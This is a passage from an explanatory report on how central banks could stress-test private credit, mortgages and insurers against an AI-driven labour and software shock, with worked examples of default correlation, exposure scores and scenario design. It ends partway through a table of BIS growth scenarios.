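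The scenario has two rounds. In the first, each participant uses about 200 economic and financial variables supplied by the Bank of England to estimate its losses and describe how it would respond. The Bank then combines the answers and tells participants how the others behaved, so that they can change their plans. A bank might intend to stop lending to funds because it assumes insurers will provide the money instead. If the insurers were planning to rely on the banks, both would learn this between the rounds.

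In the Bank of England's scenario, the cost of borrowing for companies with weak credit reaches about 18% in the second year. A company with debt of six times its earnings would need 108% of those earnings to pay interest at that rate, even if it had lost no customers. Most borrowers whose loans fell due at the peak could not afford to refinance at the market rate, so the results will depend largely on whether lenders agree to wait for repayment.

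The scenario also includes heavy losses at a large foreign life insurer that has invested a great deal in private markets. Its capital falls sharply, and investors begin to question other institutions, lending standards and the quality of credit ratings. This covers an important part of the chain, but the insurer is not a participant and its losses are set by the scenario. The exercise can therefore show how participants would react to an insurer in trouble, but not how large the software losses would have to be to cause that trouble.

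In the scenario, fear of AI disruption lowers the value of software companies, even though shortages delay new models and make AI more expensive to use. The software company in the example would therefore lose value over fears of a competitor whose product was delayed. Its revenue would fall because of the recession, not because its customers had switched.

The exercise leaves out infrastructure lending, so it will probably miss much of the private finance for data centres. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, Andrew Bailey said the Bank wanted to work as quickly as possible while limiting the burden on firms. A narrower scope makes that easier. The Bank planned to share interim findings before the end of 2026.

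### The ECB's simulation

The ECB calculated losses itself in a study by Katharina Cera, Daniel Dieckelmann and colleagues, published in the May 2026 review. They added the losses in three stages:

1. Private credit borrowers default. Among software companies, 30% default and lenders lose 80% of what those companies owe. In other industries, 10% default and lenders lose 50%.
2. Software companies that borrowed through leveraged loans and high-yield bonds default at the same rate and with the same losses.
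3. Investors panic. Share prices fall by 30% and high-yield bonds by 25%.

In the first stage, a software loan loses 30% × 80% = 24% of its value on average, and any other loan loses 10% × 50% = 5%. A fund with a fifth of its money in software loans would lose 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 5% = 8.8%. For the £1 billion fund described above, that is £88 million, and the investors who bear the first loss would absorb all of it. If the fund lent only to software companies, it would lose £240 million, and the insurer's notes would lose £40 million, or 8% of their value.

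The same arithmetic explains why the ECB found limited direct losses. Assuming software makes up a fifth of euro area insurers' €211 billion of private credit, they would lose about €19 billion in the first stage, or 0.2% of their assets. Doubling the software share to two-fifths raises the loss to only about 0.3%. An insurer with ten times the average exposure would lose 2% to 3% of its assets, which could use up a large part of its capital.

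Banks lost no more than 1.3% of their equity even after all three stages, because their exposures were small and funds must repay them before other investors. Insurers lost the most money, and pension funds lost the most relative to their assets. Both lost far more from the panic in the third stage than from the defaults, mainly because share prices fell.

Most of the loss comes from a downturn that the designers assumed, as in the European climate analysis of 2024, so the results cannot show whether defaults would cause a downturn. The ECB's finding that direct losses are manageable is more reliable, at least for the euro area as a whole. Applying that finding to American life insurers would be risky because they have closer ties to private credit managers.

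### The scenario missing from both tests

Neither exercise models AI succeeding too fast. In the Bank of England's scenario, AI development falls behind schedule. The ECB simulates a severe shock to software companies, which AI could plausibly cause, but not the higher output, displaced workers or changes in interest rates that rapid progress might bring.

Those omissions could make the ECB's estimate too high or too low. If AI made most companies more profitable, share prices might rise while software companies failed, and the largest losses in the simulation would disappear. But a 10% default rate for every industry except software would be too low for call centres, advertising agencies and other businesses that sell work AI can do. Some of them also borrow from private credit funds.

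Lenders might also recover less from each default. The ECB's 80% loss on software loans is already severe. In the earlier example, it would mean selling the company for £12 million, or twice its reduced earnings. That price could be realistic if AI kept improving, because a buyer would expect the remaining customers to leave too. Lenders can extend a loan until a recession ends, but if the company's customers have permanently moved to a cheaper product, an extension would only add to the unpaid interest.

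## Mortgages, and whether losses would arrive together

American households owe about $13 trillion on their homes, roughly nine times the size of the country's private credit market. But most people who lose their jobs keep paying their mortgages, and lenders lose nothing on many of those who stop, because the home is worth more than the debt. The damage mortgages would add to an AI transition shock depends on how long incomes stay low, what happens to local house prices, and how many other loans fail at the same time.

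### Why borrowers stop paying

Economists have three explanations for mortgage default. In a strategic default, the borrower could pay but walks away because the home is worth less than the debt (negative equity). In a cash-flow default, the borrower can't pay after losing a job, falling ill or getting divorced. A double-trigger default requires both problems. The borrower runs short of money, and negative equity rules out selling the home to clear the debt.

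*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) estimates how common each kind is among American borrowers with negative equity. Mortgage-servicing data contain neither a borrower's current income nor events such as a divorce, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, so earlier researchers had to rely on the income borrowers reported when they took out the loan. Ganong and Noel linked mortgages to checking accounts to see what happened to income around the third missed payment. They compared defaulters with negative equity to defaulters whose homes were worth more than their debts. The second group had no reason to walk away, so something must have gone wrong with their finances.

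Ganong and Noel concluded that life events alone caused 70% of the defaults, life events combined with negative equity caused 24%, and negative equity alone caused 6%.

Lost income therefore matters most for whether a borrower misses payments, and home equity for how much the lender then loses. If a £400,000 home falls in value by 20% and costs £20,000 to sell, the sale leaves £300,000. A lender owed £340,000 loses £40,000. A lender owed £240,000 is repaid in full, and the borrower keeps £60,000. So lenders usually lose money only on borrowers who have neither enough income nor enough equity.

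*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, by Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, found in American survey data that households with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as those whose head had a job. Earlier studies had found only a weak link because they used the regional unemployment rate instead of each household's own job loss, and the regional average hides the effect. For example, if 1% of employed borrowers and 3% of unemployed borrowers default, doubling unemployment from 5% to 10% raises the region's default rate only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

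Most unemployed borrowers keep paying their mortgages. Even among American households with an unemployed head or spouse and savings of less than one monthly payment, about four in five were up to date. Presumably they cut other spending, borrowed elsewhere or got help from relatives. Those measures are easier to keep up for someone who expects to find a similar job soon, and an AI shock could remove that expectation.

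### A good credit score and a well-paid office job

A credit score summarises how someone has handled debt, and does not include salary or occupation. Lenders check income when they approve a mortgage, but may not learn about a later pay cut until the payments stop. The Bank of England tries to limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages. Someone who earns £80,000 and borrows £360,000 has a loan of 4.5 times their income. If their next job pays £48,000, the same debt is 7.5 times their income.

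Supervisors mostly worry about poorer households. In its November 2026 review, the ECB warned that weaker demand for labour could cause trouble for vulnerable households. But the Bank of England thinks difficulties among the lowest-income fifth of British households pose a limited risk to the financial system, partly because they hold only 3% of mortgage debt. Professionals owe far more, so that reasoning would not apply if they lost income instead.

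Location can make this worse. In a city full of similar jobs, a laid-off borrower competes with former colleagues for the next job and has to sell a home when fewer people can afford one. The same layoffs then reduce both the borrower's income and their home equity. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics company RiskSpan, give the examples of Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary, where house prices fell by 5% to 15% after oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s. Detroit's housing market was weak for years as car makers cut jobs, while prices rose nationally.

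San Francisco may not follow the same pattern, because AI is also creating wealthy buyers there. In Carbonaro (2026), *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*, a Californian estate agent attributes rapid growth in the luxury markets of San Francisco, New York and Miami to the AI boom. If AI keeps succeeding, those buyers could support prices while office workers lose pay, and a laid-off borrower could sell the home and repay the loan. That support could disappear quickly, since the Nasdaq share index fell by 18% between 6 October and 20 November 2026. If AI shares crash, house prices could fall, but most office workers would keep their wages. Mortgage lenders would be worst off if a crash came after the workers had lost their incomes.

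### What keeps a household paying

Savings and a second income make a large difference. In this invented example, two households each take home $12,000 a month, pay $4,000 on the mortgage and can cut their other spending to $4,000. Each has $24,000 in savings. One worker in each household then loses a job. The example ignores unemployment benefits.

| | One earner | Two earners on $6,000 each |
|---|---|---|
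| Monthly income during the search for work | $0 | $6,000 |
| Monthly shortfall | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Time until savings run out | 3 months | 12 months |
| After finding a job at half the old pay | $2,000 short each month | $1,000 to spare each month |

The couple can live with a permanent pay cut that would ruin the single earner, but they are less safe if both do the same kind of work. If each has a 10% chance of losing their job and the risks are independent, both lose their jobs in 1% of cases. That rises to 4% if one partner's redundancy raises the other's risk to 40%.

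Forbearance, in which the lender lets a borrower pause or reduce payments, also gives borrowers time. In 2020 Congress gave American homeowners with federally backed mortgages the right to pause payments for up to a year. This suited the pandemic because most people who had lost work soon returned to it. In the example, a year without payments adds $48,000 to the debt, and if the borrower's income never recovers, the old monthly payment is still too high. The lender would then have to lengthen the loan, cut the interest rate or write off part of the debt.

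Most American homeowners have mortgage rates fixed for up to 30 years, so a rise in market rates does not affect their payments, while British borrowers typically fix for only a few years. In July 2026 the Bank of England expected just over five million households to face higher payments by the end of 2028, with a typical increase of £45 a month for homeowners whose fixed rates were due to end within two years. By November the forecast had risen to about 6.5 million households and an average increase of about £100, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *英银警告650万家庭房贷大涨 金融稳定风险加剧* (2026). About 430,000 households could pay at least £500 more. If AI caused interest rates to surge, as Korinek expects, many British borrowers would face higher payments within a few years.

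Higher payments do not usually cause many defaults while people have work. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2025) reported that the share of loans more than three months in arrears had stabilised at around its pre-pandemic level despite the rise in interest rates since 2022. It credited a rise of around 10% in house prices and low unemployment, which had let people find extra hours and win pay rises. A transition shock would threaten jobs and, in some cities, house prices.

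### Who takes the loss

In both the United States and Britain, the borrower's equity absorbs the first loss on a mortgage, but the two systems differ after that. In the United States, government-backed agencies guarantee most mortgages. The two best known, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy loans from lenders, package them into securities and promise to pay the investors even if the homeowners default. Private insurers and investors take on part of this risk. The government had to rescue both agencies in 2008, so taxpayers may bear some of the cost of a severe shock.

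A stress test of American banks would therefore miss most mortgage losses. However, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy loans above a size limit, and banks keep many of these larger mortgages. The borrowers are often high earners in expensive cities, so an AI shock to professionals would probably cost banks more than an ordinary recession with the same number of defaults. Forbearance can also cause trouble for the companies that collect mortgage payments, many of which are not banks, because they often have to keep paying investors for some time after homeowners stop paying.

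British banks and building societies keep most of the mortgages they make, so they bear the losses themselves. They start from a strong position, with only 0.9% of British mortgages in arrears of more than 2.5% of the balance, close to the long-run average. The Bank of England found in 2025 that the major banks could withstand unemployment of 8.5% and inflation of 10% together. That test covered part of the combination that worries Korinek, lost jobs and high interest rates. But its scenario was caused by a rise in energy prices and a breakdown in supply chains, and it did not concentrate the job losses among people with large mortgages.

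### A commercial test of AI and American mortgages

Anderson and Kogler have tried to estimate how an AI shock would affect American mortgages. They studied $196 billion of "non-QM" mortgages, about 500,000 loans that fall outside the standard federal definition of a safe mortgage. Many go to self-employed people who prove their income with bank statements, or to landlords who will repay from rent.

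The researchers did not try to predict how many jobs AI would eliminate. They took the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis and redistributed both according to how much of each area's work AI could affect. Las Vegas, Phoenix and Miami, which suffered most in 2008, had a smaller share of the damage, while Washington, Boston, San Francisco and Seattle had a larger one. RiskSpan's credit model then estimated the defaults and losses:

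| | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Losses as a share of lending | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Default rate, loans of up to 40% of the home's value | 0.96% | 2.24% |
| Default rate, loans of more than 80% of the home's value | 5.97% | 12.62% |

Defaults roughly double, but losses more than quadruple because falling house prices also reduce what lenders recover on each defaulted loan. If defaulted loans are of average size, lenders lose about 14% of each one without the shock and 30% with it. Losses stay fairly low overall because most of these borrowers have a lot of equity. Roughly half of the lending is to borrowers who owe less than 60% of their home's current value, and less than 5% is to borrowers who owe more than 80%.

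The researchers assumed that AI threatens particular cities, so the test cannot show that it does. Default rates rise by more than eight percentage points in cities such as San Francisco and by only 2.6 points in Riverside, California, mainly because the shock in the scenario is larger for San Francisco. The borrowers are also a poor sample of salaried professionals, and RiskSpan sells the kind of model it recommends.

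The result about diversification is more useful. Lenders sell most of these loans in bundles that cover homes in many cities, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a bundle's exposure to AI and the percentage-point increase in its default rate. An investor who buys individual loans in one or two technology centres doesn't have this protection.

Anderson and Kogler used location because, they say, data on borrowers' occupations are too incomplete to support assumptions about job losses. This comes close to repeating the mistake that Gerardi and colleagues identified, since a regional average is a poor substitute for knowing which borrowers have lost their jobs. The need for more complete occupation data is a more important lesson for supervisors than the estimate that 7.4% of such loans would default.

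### From one default to many

To estimate how many borrowers might default together, banks often use a one-factor model, in which one shared shock affects every borrower and each borrower also has good or bad luck of their own. The default rate after a shared shock is:

stressed default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·z) / √(1−ρ))

- p is the average default rate over good and bad years, here 2%.
- z is the size of the shared shock in standard deviations. Zero is a typical year, and higher numbers are worse.
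- ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures default correlation on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in borrowers' finances that comes from the shared shock.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a number of standard deviations into the proportion of outcomes below that number. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, so Φ⁻¹(2%) is −2.054.

In the model, each borrower has a score for financial health and defaults if it is below −2.054. A shared shock lowers everyone's score by √ρ·z. Individual luck, which has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ), then determines who falls below that threshold.

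With z = 2 and ρ = 0.15, the calculation is (−2.054 + 0.775) / 0.922 = −1.387, and Φ(−1.387) is about 8%. With ρ = 0.30, it is (−2.054 + 1.095) / 0.837 = −1.146, and the default rate is about 13%. The shock and the average default rate are the same, but the higher correlation produces about half as many defaults again. The difference depends heavily on how bad the year is:

| Shared shock | Default rate if ρ = 0.15 | Default rate if ρ = 0.30 |
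|---|---|---|
| z = 0 (typical year) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| z = 1 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| z = 2 | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| z = 3 | 16.7% | 31.2% |

The more dangerous portfolio looks safer in a typical year and almost the same as the other in a moderately bad year. A lender whose records include no severe shock to professional incomes could therefore easily underestimate the correlation among its professional borrowers.

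International capital rules already allow for some of this. The rules for banks that use their own risk models contain a formula of the same form, with ρ fixed at 0.15 for home loans and a shock of about z = 3.1. With an average default rate of 2%, the formula gives a stressed default rate of about 18%, so a bank with enough capital for that could also survive the 13% in the example. But the bank would be in trouble if ρ were really 0.30, because a shock of z = 3.1 would then cause about a third of its borrowers to default.

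The same problem arises between portfolios. A bank's mortgages, a private credit fund's software loans and a life insurer's corporate bonds each have about a 2.3% chance, or one in 44, of a shock worse than z = 2. If the three shocks are independent, all three portfolios pass z = 2 together about once in 85,000 draws (0.02275 × 0.02275 × 0.02275). If each pair of shocks has a correlation of 0.5, this happens about once in 730 draws, and if all three depend on one shock, it happens once in 44. Three supervisors could each describe the risk to their own portfolio correctly without knowing how likely a joint failure is.

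Nobody knows how correlated losses would be if AI displaced workers. Past data may understate the correlation, because past recessions did not involve a technology that could do the work of programmers, accountants and call-centre staff at the same time. A software company and its employees' mortgages may also have looked unrelated only because the company had never been in danger of failing.

There is also evidence that AI could affect borrowers in opposite directions. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied banks' own estimates of default risk for companies in four large euro area economies. As public attention to AI grew after the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% in the industries most exposed to AI, so a 2% risk would become 1.9%. Within each market, though, banks became less favourable towards the leading companies relative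 to their competitors. Those leaders then received relatively less credit, and the banks' new ranking helped predict which companies would get into trouble.

If AI mainly moves customers from one company to another, a lender to both may lose little overall. The one-factor model cannot represent this, because its shared shock pushes every borrower in the same direction. Banks' opinions of companies are also weak evidence about those companies' workers, who could lose their jobs even if AI made their employers safer borrowers. A stress test should therefore use several values of ρ and include a version in which some borrowers gain.

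### How system-wide exercises look for overlap

Lenders can add to the losses by all reacting in the same way, which a correlation formula for borrowers' defaults leaves out. Suppose three institutions each plan to raise £10 billion by selling corporate bonds in the same week, and the market can absorb £15 billion before prices fall sharply. Each plan would work if the others did nothing, so three separate stress tests would show no problem.

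System-wide exercises aim to find such conflicts. The Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report that staff at the two central banks prepared for the G7, describes three ways to run them:

- Top-down exercises, like the ECB's climate test, are quick to repeat, but the models tend to average out differences in behaviour and so miss overreactions.
- Bottom-up exercises, like the Bank of England's climate test, rely on the institutions' own estimates. Institutions may check voluntary estimates less carefully than official returns, and important foreign firms may not take part.
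- A hybrid exercise feeds the institutions' answers into a central model, which calculates how their actions would affect prices and one another. The ECB did something similar when it added contagion between banks and non-banks to the results of the EU's 2025 bank stress test.

The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024, shows that a scenario can be severe without an unprecedented event. The Bank made the shock large enough that most participants had to act to restore their cash or capital, but no asset price moved by more than it had over some past ten-day period. The scenario also included the failure of a medium-sized hedge fund, which strongly influenced how banks behaved. Participants overestimated how much new borrowing they could get in the repo market. An AI exercise could use the same approach, combining moderate falls in professional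 employment, software revenue and city house prices instead of an extreme fall in one of them.

French authorities designed the exercise they launched in October 2025 differently, giving participants a market shock of a severity expected once in a thousand ten-day periods without telling them its cause. This "fog of war" shows how institutions react when they know only that prices have moved. For AI, a scenario with a stated cause would probably reveal more. A lender that believes it is in an ordinary recession will wait for borrowers to recover, but one that believes AI has permanently replaced their work may refuse to refinance them.

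Both exercises examined a shortage of cash over about ten days. Mortgage borrowers who lose their jobs can take months to use up their savings, so an AI exercise would need a horizon of several years. According to the Banque de France and the Bank of England, a longer exercise about solvency has to connect market losses, bad loans, capital and the wider economy. Their report lists the markets for bonds, short-term funding, repo and derivatives as important to the system, but does not include mortgages. The Bank of England's current private markets exercise has the longer horizon, but focuses on companies and their investors.

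The models have gaps too. Many assume that outside investors will always buy what troubled institutions sell, which is doubtful in a test meant to cover the whole system. The report also calls financial conglomerates a blind spot, which matters for AI because some private credit managers own life insurers.

Even a well-designed exercise would miss the overlap between a bank's loan to a software company and its mortgages to that company's staff if the bank did not know where its mortgage borrowers worked. Participating banks would have to report that information, or the supervisor would have to estimate it.

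### What lenders do not know about borrowers' jobs

Occupation matters because the early signs of AI's effect on hiring are clearer by occupation than by other categories. *Canaries in the column?* (2026), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, compared online job advertisements across 26 British occupations. Advertisements had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of −0.70 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). The evidence covers hiring, not layoffs, but it suggests that a test based on regions or broad industries would obscure the pattern.

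Suppose two banks' mortgage customers live in the same city and have identical credit scores, incomes and home equity, so the banks' usual data show no difference between the two groups. AI then severely cuts pay in the occupations of 30% of the first bank's customers and 10% of the second's. If 10% of the affected borrowers and 1% of everyone else default, the first bank's default rate is 3.7% and the second's is 1.9%.

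American lenders ask for an applicant's employer and job title, but people change jobs during a mortgage that lasts decades, and a title such as "analyst" could describe many kinds of work. To run an AI test, lenders and supervisors would need several facts that they often lack:

- each borrower's current occupation and employer, in standard categories that allow comparisons between lenders
- the same information about a partner whose income helps to pay the mortgage
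- current income and savings, as well as the amounts at the time of the application
- what workers in that occupation typically earn after losing a job

In January 2026, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution published an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could recover from losing a job to AI. Loan officers are highly exposed to AI and have a poor ability to recover, according to Mortgage Professional America's *AI is coming for loan officers. Some will adapt. Many will not*. A lender that knew its borrowers' occupations could use the index to separate those who would probably find comparable work from those facing a lasting pay cut.

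Supervisors know much more about companies than about households. Buchetti and colleagues could do their study because euro area central banks share a register called AnaCredit, which records individual loans to companies along with each bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk. It does not cover loans to households. The Bank of England has begun work on AI scenarios, starting with share prices. In July 2026 its staff examined a scenario in which US shares fell 45% after disappointment about AI's profitability. In the scenario, UK GDP fell by 2.2 percentage points, well within the range of the Bank's existing tests. They left the effects of AI on the labour market for further work.

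Ganong and Noel's study shows that the gap can be filled. A bank that holds a customer's current account can often see when wages arrive, who pays them and whether they have fallen. Lenders without such accounts could survey a sample of borrowers, and a statistics agency could match anonymous mortgage records to tax or payroll data. A sample without names would be enough for a stress test, which only has to estimate how many borrowers are at risk.

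Collecting the data from every applicant would give lenders a new reason to reject some of them. In WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers, what happens when they can’t pay their mortgages?* (2026), one commentator thought lenders might demand larger down payments from people in occupations prone to AI layoffs. Another doubted that rising unemployment would change how lenders compare an applicant's debts with income. Larger down payments would protect lenders, but they would also keep some people from buying homes because of job losses that might never happen. An anonymous sample would let supervisors measure the risk without exposing individual applicants to this.

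## Where the climate analogy breaks down

A supervisor who knew every borrower's occupation would still have to decide how and when AI will affect each one. In the climate exercises, multiplying a carbon price by a company's emissions gives a rough figure for its extra costs, which can then be fed into standard models. There is no equivalent figure for AI, so most of the difficulty in copying the method comes at the first step, before standard models can be used.

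| Link in the chain | Climate exercises | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the shock | Emissions, in tonnes | Capability, cost and adoption, with no common unit |
| What sets its size | A carbon price | No single lever, since companies decide task by task |
| Shared paths | The NGFS scenarios | A few small sets with different variables |
| Damage by industry | Emissions per euro of value added, where more is worse | Exposure scores, where more can be better or worse |
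| Effect on the whole economy | Usually a modest loss of GDP | GDP may rise while some people's incomes fall |
| Default estimates | Past downturns | Past downturns, with less reason to expect incomes to recover |
| Losses at each firm | Records of loans and securities | The same records, plus borrowers' occupations |

### Capability, cost and adoption

A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whether it comes from a cement plant or a lorry, so modellers can add tonnes together and plot them over time. The economic effect of AI depends on what the systems can do, what they cost to run and how many companies use them. A system that does a paralegal's research perfectly will not affect anyone's pay if it costs more than the paralegal, or if law firms don't trust it.

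Estimates of AI adoption in 2025 differ by a factor of ten, even though adoption looks like the easiest of these to measure. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology that year, according to the Eurostat figures in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), the special feature in the ECB's November review. Another ECB study surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Around 70% of them used AI to some extent, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). A scenario that doubles adoption would therefore raise it to 40% on Eurostat's measure and 14% on the strictest one, and would be impossible on the broadest. EconoTimes reports that the ECB feature warns against comparing such surveys directly, because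 their definitions, populations and questions differ.

Capability is also a poor guide to the size of the shock. People often finish a task in 20% to 50% less time with AI, according to studies that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reviews in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). Yet most estimates of AI's effect on economy-wide productivity growth are below one percentage point a year. Much of the gap depends on how many tasks companies use AI for. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%, the economy saves 1.5% of its total costs when companies use AI for tasks that make up 5% of those costs, and 15% when they use the same technology for tasks that make up half.

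The slowest tasks can also hold back the rest. Even if AI designs a house in an hour, the buyer still has to wait for bricklayers to build it. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that such bottlenecks could keep rapid progress in automated tasks from speeding up overall growth.

One of the lowest forecasts, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise productivity by a total of only 0.66% over ten years. Stefan Kerbl of Austria's central bank points out in *Good AI, bad for banks?* (2025) that this estimate leaves out scientific discoveries made with AI, which could help every industry. Kerbl is also wary of the much higher forecasts from leaders of the AI industry. These leaders work mainly on research and coding, where AI is unusually strong, and they need to persuade investors. Climate modellers also disagree about many things, but they agree on how much a power station emits.

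### No price to set and no budget to meet

Designers of a climate test can also make it harsher by raising the carbon price, a change that everyone understands, including critics who think the higher price implausible. *Who's Afraid of Carbon Transition Risk?*, an article from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, reports a stress test of Dutch pension funds in which a carbon tax of €200 a tonne reduced the value of the funds' corporate bonds by 4.2% and a tax of €400 reduced it by 7.4%.

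The nearest thing to a carbon price in AI is the cost of a machine's work compared with a person's. Suppose a company pays an employee £60 to do a task. An AI system does it for £50, but checking the result takes £15 of someone's time, so the company keeps the employee. If the price of the AI falls by a fifth, to £40, the total cost falls from £65 to £55 and the company switches. Many companies with similar costs might switch at about the same time. To build a scenario this way, a supervisor would need the AI price, the wage and the cost of checking for thousands of tasks. The cost of checking depends on how reliable the AI is, which changes with every new model.

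In a climate scenario, the government usually causes the shock by taxing or banning emissions, so the designers can assume a policy and choose its date. Companies would cause an AI transition shock, and governments would respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. Designers of an AI scenario therefore need a theory of how politicians behave under pressure.

Climate scenarios get much of their structure from the carbon budget, which means emissions must fall faster if cuts start later. No similar budget fixes how much work AI must take over by 2050. A slow start to AI adoption might give workers time to retrain, or it might end in a rush if one company's success with AI forces all its rivals to follow. Scenario designers can assume either outcome, because no physical constraint rules one out.

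AI scenarios have no counterpart to global warming either. Climate exercises could compare the cost of a transition with the cost of unchecked warming without one. If AI spreads slowly, however, lenders face ordinary growth, perhaps with a fall in technology shares.

Another advantage of a common set of scenarios is that other researchers can reuse it. The Dutch central bank published its method in an appendix, *Modelling the energy transition risk stress test* (2018), and the NGFS published paths that anyone could use. Van der Burgt's *The effects of climate transition risk on an investment portfolio* combined the two, projecting the Dutch vulnerability factors from 2024 to 2050 under two NGFS scenarios. Projected share prices fell sharply in chemicals, energy and transport, and much less in finance, law, accounting and consultancy. Finance and professional services are among the industries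 where American companies use AI most, so a lender that shifted its loans from oil companies to consultancies would reduce its climate transition risk but increase its AI transition risk.

### How researchers build exposure scores

To divide the damage among industries, an AI test would need a replacement for emissions intensity. The usual candidate is an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI can do.

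Most scores start from a description of what people in each occupation do. Researchers rate how well AI can perform each task, or how far it has the abilities the task requires, and then average the ratings. Take an accountant who spends half the day on bookkeeping, 30% of it preparing tax returns and 20% advising clients. If AI's ratings for these tasks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the occupation's score is:

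0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67

The industry's score is the average across its staff. If an accounting firm's staff is 70% accountants, 20% administrators with a score of 0.7 and 10% managers with a score of 0.3, it scores about 0.64. (All these ratings are invented.) Most of the indices that Buchetti and colleagues used to study European banks work roughly like this. One instead classifies industries by their observed AI skills, innovation and use, so it reflects what companies are doing and not only what AI could do.

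Either way, the score doesn't show whether AI will increase or reduce the amount of labour a firm needs. Suppose AI lets the accounting firm produce 50% more per hour. If its clients buy 20% more of its services, it needs 1.2 / 1.5 = 80% of the hours it used before. If lower prices attract so many clients that sales rise by 80%, it needs 1.8 / 1.5 = 120% of the hours and has to hire. The firm's score is 0.64 in both cases. The result depends on whether demand grows faster than productivity, and a list of tasks contains no information about that. Kerbl contrasts healthcare, where people would probably want more of the service if it became easier to provide, with potato crisps, which people can eat only in limited amounts.

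AI can also help a company while hurting its workers. The BIS found that productivity has grown faster since late 2024 in American industries more exposed to AI, and that some of this growth came with weaker hiring. If that continued, a bank's loans to those companies might become safer while its mortgages to their staff became riskier. A single score for the industry would then be wrong for one or the other.

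Banks seem to have noticed some of this. After the release of ChatGPT, they lowered their default estimates for companies in the most exposed industries. Buchetti and colleagues found that when public attention to AI rose by one standard deviation, the estimates fell by about 7% for companies that used relatively little labour and by about 3% for the rest. One possible explanation is that a company with few staff sees AI as a way to do its existing work more cheaply, whereas a company that mainly sells its employees' time has to worry that customers will stop paying for it.

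Banks that already lent heavily to an exposed industry were more optimistic than other banks lending to the same company. Their risk estimates fell by a further 11% to 16%. This could reflect inside knowledge or a reluctance to think badly of an industry in which they had a lot of money. The data can't yet show which, because the disagreement between the two groups of banks doesn't predict which group was right. The researchers also measured exposure by industry and did not observe whether individual borrowers used AI.

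### The vulnerability factor with AI scores

The Dutch formula divides each industry's emissions intensity by the average for the economy. Exposure scores can easily replace emissions in this formula. In an example with three invented sectors, the macroeconomic model projects a 10% overall fall in share prices.

| Sector | Share of value added (w) | Exposure score (e) | w × e | Factor | Share prices if exposure is harmful | Share prices if office services gain |
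|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office services | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 / 0.26 = 2.3 | −23% | +23% |
| Shops and factories | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 / 0.26 = 1.2 | −12% | −12% |
| Care and construction | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 / 0.26 = 0.4 | −4% | −4% |
| Whole economy | 100% | | 0.26 | 1.0 | −10% | −0.8% |

The final column changes only one sign, so that office services gain from AI as much as they would otherwise have lost. Overall, share prices now barely fall.

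The ranking of investors can also reverse, depending on whether AI exposure harms or helps a sector. A fund with 60% of its shares in office services, 30% in shops and factories and 10% in care and construction loses about 18% if exposure is harmful. A fund with 10%, 30% and 60% in the same sectors loses 8%, so it looks much safer. If office services gain instead, the first fund makes 10% and the second loses 3.5%. In that case, a supervisor who had told the first fund to sell its office services shares would have harmed it considerably.

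The reversal is smaller for lenders, because a lender gets its money back with interest whether the borrower's shares rise by 3% or 23%. Gains among the winners therefore help a bank much less than they help a shareholder, so a test of loans has to look at the losers separately even when the average looks fine.

The formula also causes trouble if AI raises share prices overall. If the macroeconomic model projects a 5% rise, the same factors give gains of 12%, 6% and 2%, with the largest gain going to the most exposed sector. No sector can show a loss, because the top-down method only distributes the overall gain among them.

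Giving office services a negative score would not fix this. The average exposure would be only 0.02 (−0.12 + 0.09 + 0.05), and dividing by such a small number produces factors of −30, 15 and 5. With an overall fall of 0.8%, these give the changes in the last column. With a fall of 2%, the same factors give a gain of 60% for office services and losses of 30% and 10% for the others. A small revision to the national forecast would therefore change every industry's result substantially. If the gains and losses cancelled out exactly, the formula would divide by zero.

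The Dutch team did not face this problem because it could safely assume that no industry has negative emissions. An AI exercise would do better to set a separate path for each industry, as the Bank of England did in its climate exercise, and add up the results afterwards. Each path could then go up or down. The designers would have to state explicitly which industries they expected to lose out, and could rerun the test with a different list.

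### Four growth paths from the BIS

Several institutions have begun to write AI scenarios, though none plays the role that the NGFS scenarios play for climate. The BIS set is the closest to a worked-out economic model. It divides the economy into tasks that people or AI can do. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and the two groups spend different shares of any extra income. Companies invest in automating another task only if they expect customers to be able to buy what it produces.

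The BIS built four scenarios running to 2060 by varying how much work AI can take over and how far innovation depends on consumers' spending. The natural rate in the last column is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps.

| Scenario | Growth in output | Workers' share of income | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Little affected | Unchanged |
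| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed margin | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all | Higher |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Higher |
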